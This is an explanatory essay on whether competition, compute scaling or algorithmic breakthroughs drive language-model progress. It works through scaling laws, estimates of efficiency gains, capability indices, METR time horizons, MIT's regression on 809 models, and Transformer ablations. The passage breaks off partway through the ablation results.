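# What drives rapid AI progress: competition and compute, or individual breakthroughs?

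## What does it mean to say that racing, rather than new ideas, drives AI progress?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved very quickly since the late 2010s. A popular explanation is that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and behind them the United States and China, are racing each other. On this view, fear of falling behind makes them spend more on computing power ("compute"), and more compute makes better models. People who hold this view often add that individual ideas and researchers matter little, since anyone with enough chips would have made roughly the same progress.

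The argument that racing drives AI progress has three steps: rivalry raises spending, spending buys compute, and compute raises capability. Few people dispute the second step. The other two are separate claims, the first being that developers buy so much compute because they are competing with each other, and the third that compute accounts for most of the improvement in the models.

The claim that competition drives AI progress and the claim that compute does can each be true without the other. A company with no competitors and a hundred million paying customers would keep buying chips if bigger models sold better, and capability would climb with compute without any race. If extra compute had stopped helping, five companies racing each other would spend the money on researchers and data instead, and the race would speed up progress through ideas. Evidence for one claim, such as a tight correlation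 between compute and capability or a chief executive's admission that they fear a competitor, is therefore not evidence for the other.

The added claim about ideas and people does not follow from either of the other two. Compute might produce most of the gains only because somebody found a method that could use it.

### Where the argument comes from

The claim about production is the older of the two. In May 2018, Amodei and Hernandez published an analysis on OpenAI's blog that became known as "AI and Compute", according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). The analysis measured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a later version of the page, gives the full method. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the analysts counted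 the operations in the network and checked the result by multiplying the speed of its two graphics chips by the days they ran. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that came out five years later, used about 300,000 times as much compute. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every three and a half months.

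Amodei and Hernandez named three factors behind AI progress (algorithms, data and compute) and said they concentrated on compute because it was easy to count. That justifies measuring compute but doesn't show that it matters most. They also listed important results that had needed very little compute. For example, training the original Transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, only about fifteen times as much as AlexNet.

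They attributed the growth to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and "being willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". This explanation does not involve rivals, so it gives little support to the idea that racing was the motive. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that experiments growing at that rate would soon become unaffordable, which leaves open who would keep paying and why.

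The best-known statement of the production claim came the next year, in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but a more general method using far more computation later beat those programs. In chess, for example, the program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of people who had spent years encoding human chess knowledge. Sutton's claim concerns which kind of idea lasts, though people often quote him as if he had said that ideas do not count. The methods that won in his examples, search and learning, are themselves ideas. He explains the supply of compute by the falling price of computation, which again involves no race.

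Then Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the relation. They trained many language models, from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) up to 1.5 billion, and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With model size and data chosen well for the budget, loss followed a power law in compute:

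L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ a constant. The exponent is small. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a drop of about 3.4 percent, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 percent. The returns diminish, but they diminish predictably, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered: Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and move the loss only slightly.

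A company could now estimate how much a bigger training run would reduce loss before paying for it. That made the link between spending and capability much firmer than it had been in 2018. But loss doesn't directly measure usefulness, and the finding about shape concerns only variations on the Transformer. It is not evidence of what would have happened if nobody had invented that design.

### Effective compute

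Better methods and data also raise capability, and researchers usually measure their effect in units of compute. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the improvement may come from data rather than algorithms. The size of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise for the older method to match the newer one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained.

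Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10^24 operations. This year it uses 5 × 10^24, and its methods are three times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15, meaning that last year's methods would have needed 15 times as many operations as last year to match this year's model. Two years of growth at these rates would multiply effective compute by 225.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given date, and also to their developers.) The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others covering 2012 to 2023, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls canonical.

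The 3 is much less certain than the 5. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of about 10, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that the rate may depend on the benchmark that defines the "level of performance".

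A deeper problem with multiplying the two numbers is that they may not be independent. Researchers found that a modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM, the older design it displaced, was 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. A method whose advantage changes with the amount of compute is called a scale-dependent innovation. If such innovations are common, part of the apparent threefold yearly gain from new ideas actually comes from running old ideas with more compute.

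### Two yardsticks for capability

Ordinary benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions, are poor instruments for measuring progress over several years. Models soon score close to 100 percent, and after that the test cannot tell a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by stitching many benchmarks together into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that

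score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the real scores, of which the 2025 paper had 1,324, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No dates and no compute figures go in, so nobody has built the upward trend into the method.

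Putting different tests on a common scale depends on overlap between them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 (March 2023) got 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. GPT-5 got 87 percent on the mock AIME and 25 percent on the harder FrontierMath. The mock AIME connects the other two tests, and on the common scale GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 about 150. The first reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top score has risen about 14 points a year.

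The index's main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Which model is ahead can even depend on which skills are measured. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

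The time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and runs each model on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50 percent time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall as the logarithm of human time rises, then finds where it crosses 50 percent. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

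The time horizon measures task difficulty, though many readers take it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The measure is also imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

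The more serious problem is that nearly all of METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be marked by a program, whereas much real work is neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, draws on OpenAI's records of its own research work, where horizons at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out the same month and partly addresses such criticism by using longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the results useful when models had to design new evaluations.

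A chart of the ECI shows a straight line, while a chart of time horizons curves sharply upward. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), so the two charts largely show the same improvement on different axes.

### What counts as a driver

"Driver" is a vague term, but one way to make it precise is to estimate how much later a given capability would have arrived without a particular factor. Measuring the delay in months or years also avoids some of the problems with capability scales, because the date at which models pass a threshold is meaningful even if nobody can say whether two steps on the scale are equal.

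If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a capability that needs 15 times today's effective compute arrives in one year. If training compute stopped growing while efficiency kept improving, the capability would take about two and a half years (log 15 / log 3), a delay of some 18 months. If methods stopped improving while compute kept growing, the delay would be about 8 months. On these numbers, compute is the bigger driver. But the ranking reverses if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's guess. A capability that would arrive in one year at that rate would be delayed about 8 months by freezing compute and about 17 months by freezing methods. The ranking therefore depends on the rate of efficiency growth, the least certain number in the calculation. Both versions probably understate the importance of compute, since researchers need chips to test their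 ideas and scale-dependent methods yield smaller gains on small compute budgets.

The Transformer is one example of a new idea. If LSTMs had remained the best design, and the compute gap were the 26-fold one found in the experiments, developers whose compute grew fivefold a year would have needed about two years to close it with chips alone. At larger budgets the gap would presumably be wider and the delay longer. But somebody else might have found the Transformer, or something nearly as good, within months. Historians call it multiple discovery when two or more people or teams make the same discovery independently. A breakthrough is a single new idea, traceable to a person or team, without which capability would have stayed lower for a substantial time. By that definition, an idea can be important without being a breakthrough if a second team was close behind.

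The effect of removing a rival is harder to estimate, because a rival both builds its own models and puts pressure on other companies. Losing its models matters little when the field is close. Two points separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. The claim that racing drives progress rests on competitive pressure (also called "race dynamics"), the incentive to develop faster because a rival may otherwise get ahead. Suppose, as an invented example, that compute would have grown threefold a year without this pressure instead of fivefold. Effective compute would then grow 9 times a year rather than 15. A capability due in one year would come about three months late, and one due in four years would come almost a year late. Nobody can observe the real growth rate without competitive pressure, and estimating it requires knowing what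 companies would have spent with the same technology and customers but no rivals.

### The rival explanations

Three of the alternatives to the racing story dispute its claim about what produces progress. One credits a few decisive ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines whether efficiency gains come from many small improvements or a few large ones. If a few large ones produced most of the gains, losing one of them might have delayed progress by years. By contrast, Ho judged in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that efficiency gains of every kind had mattered less than compute over the previous decade.

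Better data is the second alternative, and it is easy to overlook because it is usually counted as algorithmic progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use models to write some of it. They also train small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A high estimate of algorithmic progress may therefore reflect the work of cleaning and producing data more than new ideas.

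Commercial demand, by contrast, is an alternative explanation for the motive, and it is compatible with the production claim. Companies buy chips to serve customers as well as to train models. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI observed that most neural-network computing went to running models for users, which meant firms could afford, or repurpose, much larger fleets of chips for training. Demand and rivalry are hard to tell apart from outside, because a company that fails to serve its customers usually loses them to a competitor, and either concern can lead it to order the same chips.

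The last alternative is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

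## How much of the gain in AI capability comes from more compute?

Because effective compute is training compute times efficiency, splitting the credit between the two calls for logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. If training compute grows by a factor a each year and efficiency by a factor b, compute's share of the growth is

share = log a / (log a + log b)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for 59 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency also grew fivefold, each would account for half. Economists split a country's growth between machinery and better technology in much the same way.

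Analysts using this approach don't observe efficiency directly. They estimate how much the extra compute should have helped, then attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. If they underestimate the benefit of compute, they overestimate progress in methods.

Another approach starts from individual models and estimates the effects of compute, release date and developer together. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT published a study of this kind in February 2026, covering 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is the best quantitative support so far for the claim that compute produces most of the gains.

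### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether the leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning methods that their rivals lack, or simply train bigger models. They took most of their scores from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and added proprietary models from other sources. The scores are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. For training compute they used a standard approximation:

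C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because running one token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more.

They then fitted this equation:

log(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(Cᵢ) + δ_t + ν_j + εᵢ

On the left, yᵢ is model i's score, corrected for lucky guesses. Taking the log-odds of this score stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where gains are harder to get. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 73 percent becomes 1 and 88 percent becomes 2.

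On the right, β₀ is a constant and β_c is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. The term δ_t is the same for every model released in period t, so it captures what the whole field learned from one period to the next. The study has three periods, each lasting nine months to a year. The term ν_j is developer j's advantage over small developers, which is its secret sauce, if it has any. The remainder, εᵢ, is the "model effect".

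The estimate of β_c was 0.79, so a model scoring 50 percent would reach about 69 percent with ten times the compute. Raising 10 to the power of any other effect divided by 0.79 gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The effect of being released in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) rather than the first (October 2022 to September 2023) was 0.69. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, a late model scored as well as an early one with 7.5 times its compute. The midpoints of those periods are a little over nineteen months apart, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year. The effect for the middle period was already 0.70, so the estimates show no further gain after it, but the margins of error are too wide to conclude that shared progress stopped.

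Some of the developer effects were larger than this shared gain. Surprisingly, Nvidia and Microsoft ranked highest, with an advantage over small developers equivalent to using about 61 times as much compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had estimated advantages of around tenfold, but these were too uncertain to rule out no advantage. Mertens and colleagues also found that one company can train two models that differ 41-fold in efficiency.

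### Why compute explains a third of the differences, or most of them

The sizes of these effects do not show how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. That is hard to work out because the factors overlap. Later models tend to be bigger, and so do models from rich companies. To separate the factors, the MIT team used a Shapley decomposition, a game theory technique for dividing a joint payoff among partners.

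Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute alone explains 40 percent of the variation, release date alone explains 20 percent, and the two together explain 50 percent. Compute then adds 40 percentage points if it enters the equation first, but only 30 if it enters second. The decomposition averages over every possible order, which gives 35 points for compute and 15 for release date, adding up to the combined 50.

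Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation. Company effects explained 14 to 18 percent, and shared progress explained very little. Model effects accounted for nearly half, the share that size, date and developer did not explain.

Developers adapted 211 base models for different purposes to produce 770 of the models on the leaderboard. Mertens and colleagues generally assigned each adapted version the same training-token count as its base model. Dozens of versions of one base model can therefore have almost the same compute but quite different scores, and compute cannot explain those differences.

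The best models of different years, by contrast, used very different amounts of compute. The study's leading model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent and used an estimated 10^23.9 operations. In the last period it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent and 10^27.6. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 powers of ten. At 0.79 log-odds per power of ten, that accounts for a rise of about 2.9. The 7.5-fold shared gain is equivalent to 0.88 powers of ten, or a rise of about 0.7. By these estimates, compute contributed about four times as much as shared progress, or 81 percent of their sum.

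That calculation leaves out the company effect, which adds 0.3, and the model effect, which subtracts 1.3. Including them brings the total to 2.5, less than the contribution of compute alone. This means GPT-4.5 scored much worse than a model of its supposed size should have.

The result reverses for small models. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6 percent with 10^23.1 operations, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0 percent with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as many. Compute contributed −1.4 to that comparison, and shared progress and Nvidia's own methods made up for it in roughly equal parts. The compute required for modest scores fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period. The study finds that the improvement in methods looked small among the top developers because they added so much compute.

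### Faster estimates of algorithmic progress

A gain of 3.5 times a year is close to the older threefold figure from the 2024 paper by Ho and others. That paper modelled a language model's loss as

L = E + A / (N q_N)^α + B / (D q_D)^β

where N and D are again parameters and training data, and E is a level of loss that no model can get below. The multipliers q_N and q_D represent how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. Ho and his co-authors let both multipliers grow exponentially with the calendar, fitted the equation to past models, and read off the rate at which the compute needed for a given loss had fallen. Over ten years their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

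For a while several estimates seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists the threefold rate alongside a figure of about 3, which Gundlach and others derived from the prices of open models, and a figure of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called it a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. Compute accounts for 70 percent of the growth in effective compute if the figure is 2, and slightly less than half if it is 6.

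Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues, who built the common capability scale behind the ECI, also used it to estimate efficiency. They assumed that capability equals a constant k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for the quality of the model's methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching that rise with compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 a year, so by these central estimates compute and efficiency contributed almost equally. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the efficiency gain rose to about 9-fold a year. Their full range of estimates ran from no progress to 50-fold a year.

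Anson Ho later collected the published estimates for Epoch AI. Including margins of error, they ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Combining some of them with fivefold growth in compute gives very different answers about what drives progress.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in Epoch AI's survey | 1.1 | 94% |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 59% |
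| MIT study, converted to a yearly rate | 3.5 | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 47% |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10 | 41% |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 37% to 28% |
| Highest in Epoch AI's survey | 300 | 22% |

Even at the MIT study's rate of shared progress, compute's share here is only 56 percent, far below 80 percent. The difference comes from how fast compute grew, since a 5,000-fold increase in under two years is much faster than fivefold a year, which would have produced about a 14-fold increase in the nineteen months between the study's periods.

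The other estimates differ for a few reasons. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks don't stay useful for several years. Some analysts pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it and fit a trend to their training compute, which may leave only a handful of data points. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would give an absurd efficiency gain of 5^12, or some 240 million times, a year.

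Ho still thinks the true rate is severalfold a year, because different approaches support this. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, an older exam related to the one in the MIT study, although the two models used about the same amount of training compute. From this comparison he estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. His guess of 10 times a year is higher because it includes training after the initial stage, which most published estimates capture poorly. Part of any such gain comes from better data, and part may come from running older methods at larger scale.

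### Whitfill's objection

A more basic problem is that developers do not choose their compute at random. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill pointed out that Ho and others (2024) assumed all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. An analyst who cannot observe the quality of the methods will then attribute its effects, good or bad, to compute or data.

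The error can go in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the analyst may attribute all of their models' success to data and underestimate progress in methods. But a company with better methods may not need a large dataset. Whitfill imagines Anthropic beating xAI with a modest dataset because its methods are better, while xAI uses a massive one to compensate. Because large datasets would then go with weak methods, extra data would look less useful than it is, and the analyst would overestimate progress in methods.

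Whitfill found a hint that the second error is the one that occurred. In the equation above, β measures how quickly loss falls as data grows, and the estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and his co-authors had estimated about 0.04 from their collection of models. If the experiments are right, Ho and his co-authors overstated the rate of progress around ninefold. The correction applies to the exponential rate, so a gain of 3 times a year would shrink to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13 times, and compute's share would rise to 93 percent.

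Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations in which the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year. The standard method gave 16.5 percent when data size and the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on his assumption about how much the hidden quality varies, but they show that the bias could be large enough to change the answer.

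The MIT study avoids part of the problem by including a separate term for each developer, so a company that is consistently better than the rest does not distort the estimate for compute. Differences within a company can still distort it, and the 41-fold spread suggests those are large. If a developer tries many recipes in small runs and spends heavily only on those that work, the big models will have both more compute and better recipes, and the study will attribute the gains from both to compute. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their methods.

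### How firm is the 80 to 90 percent?

The MIT figure depends heavily on the training compute of a few secretive companies' models. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, for example. For such models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, the website of Alan D. Thompson (not the Thompson of the MIT study). He estimates the number of parameters (N) and multiplies it by an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters (r) to get the number of training tokens (D). Compute is then 6 × N × D = 6rN², so if the parameter estimate is off by a factor of 2, the compute estimate is off by a factor of 4. One Epoch AI analyst allowed for a factor of 2 error in his own estimate of the size of OpenAI's o1.

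The estimate that training GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 operations, or about 4 × 10^27, is probably far too high. Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10^25, about a sixtieth as much, though it labels the figure as low-precision. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, so even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10^27. At 40 percent of full speed, which is more realistic, the total would be between about 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26.

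Using Epoch AI's lower compute figure in the MIT equation reduces compute's contribution from 2.9 to 1.5. Adding 0.7 for shared progress and 0.3 for company effects gives 2.5, which matches the rise in the score, so GPT-4.5 no longer appears to underperform. This match may be misleading, because Epoch AI infers some of its compute figures from benchmark scores. With the hardware-based range, compute contributes between 1.7 and 2.3. That is still the largest contribution, roughly two to three times that of shared progress.

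The result also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Llama 2 70B was not the best model in 2023. GPT-4 came out earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about 26 times as many. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew perhaps 3-fold on Epoch AI's direct figures and 6- to 27-fold on the hardware-based ones. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, compute contributed 0.4 to 1.1, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. Because that range includes 0.7, it is unclear which contributed more at the frontier. The calculation is also rough, since correcting the compute figures throughout the data would change the 0.79.

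Mertens and colleagues knew that the outside estimates were unreliable, so they repeated their analysis without them. In this version, the last leading model was DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compute contributed 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. They concluded that scaling was still the dominant source of growth at the frontier. However, the published breakdown for this version contains a mistake. The listed parts add up to 1.2, but the stated total is 2.5, and the scores imply a total of 1.8.

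The study's compute estimate for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8, is also doubtful, because the model is missing from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25. A likely explanation is that DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Thompson notes that such a model can have ten times as many parameters as it uses at once. If the study calculated compute from the total number of parameters, it could have overstated compute tenfold. Correcting an error of that size would lower compute's contribution to about 0.7, the same as that of shared progress.

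The study's results for the 61 larger models from major developers point to the same conclusion. Among these models, the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute fell from 0.79 to 0.47, while the effect of a later release date rose to 0.80. This could be because compute was overstated for the biggest models or because additional compute brings diminishing returns. Applying the new values to the assumed 5,000-fold growth in compute gives 1.7 for compute and 0.8 for shared progress, which lowers compute's share from 81 percent to 68 percent.

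The evidence is also narrow. The main result is based on one exam, with a mathematics test, MATH Level 5, as a check. The data end in March 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they could not measure the compute that such models use while answering. The formula 6 × N × D also misses most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, because D counts only the tokens in the training data. When the researchers added ten reasoning models as a test, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, but non-reasoning models, the kind the study covers, have gained only 6 points a year.

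### Compute after GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, broke the pattern the study describes. Each whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

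Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to advances in post-training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to shape how it uses what it has learned. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, so a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

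In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, data and time than it had. Epoch AI adds that commercial pressure made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

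GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The biggest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

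This weakens the claim that compute produces most of the gains. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it grew about 16-fold in the two and a half years from GPT-4 to the best models of autumn 2025, while the compute of the leading models grew less than threefold. On that basis, compute accounted for less than 30 percent of the progress over that period.

Training compute covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, based on the range of chips, days and prices that Epoch AI considers likely. Much of the rest went to experiments and to runs that nobody outside the company saw. Epoch AI puts the total for 2025 at about $9 billion, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even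 though its final run was smaller.

Epoch AI also predicted in September 2025 that the shift away from big runs would be temporary, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its reasoning was that developers could multiply post-training so quickly because it started as a tiny part of the budget. Once post-training is as large as pre-training, tripling it means roughly doubling the whole budget.

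Public figures are too sparse to confirm that. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that frontier training compute has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, some 10,000-fold in all. But the largest publicly known training runs have hardly grown since early 2025. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations, at 4.6 × 10^26. In July 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI.

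## Are the important ideas separable from the compute they run on?

Splitting the credit between compute and methods assumes that a better method gives the same advantage at any amount of compute. If it halves the compute needed for a small training run, it should also halve the compute needed for a large one. Many improvements to language models seem to roughly fit this assumption. The Transformer is the most important improvement, but its advantage over the older design grows with compute, so no single number describes how much it contributed.

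### What the Transformer changed

Before the Transformer, the leading design for language models was the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, and after each token it updates its memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. It cannot process the thousandth token until it has processed the previous 999, and it can use information from the beginning of the text only if that information is still in its memory after all those updates.

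A Transformer uses a mechanism called self-attention to compare each token directly with all the earlier ones and give the most weight to those that seem relevant. To continue "The keys to the old wooden cabinet", for example, it can use "keys" to predict "are" rather than "is". During training the whole text is already available, so the network can process every token at once. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

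Graphics chips do thousands of calculations simultaneously, which suits the Transformer much better than a network that must work step by step, such as an LSTM. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) regard this as the Transformer's main benefit. They add that attention has a large overhead, which is why earlier research found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. In the original 2017 English-to-German translation experiments, a basic Transformer beat the best earlier system and took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train, about a twenty-third of the earlier system's 7.7 × 10^19.

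Parallel processing cannot fully explain the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because compute-equivalent gain counts arithmetic operations, not hours. Measured by operations, Transformers still improve faster than LSTMs as compute increases. A plausible reason is that an LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, but the experiments that measured the difference did not test its cause.

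### Many small gains and two large ones

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech ran those experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They wanted to know which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. In a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. With the older way of encoding word order, it needed 44 percent more compute. With an older activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), it needed 17 percent more. An older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters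 during training, raised the requirement by 67 percent. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range back to its earlier position raised it by 87 percent. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments are, made almost no difference.

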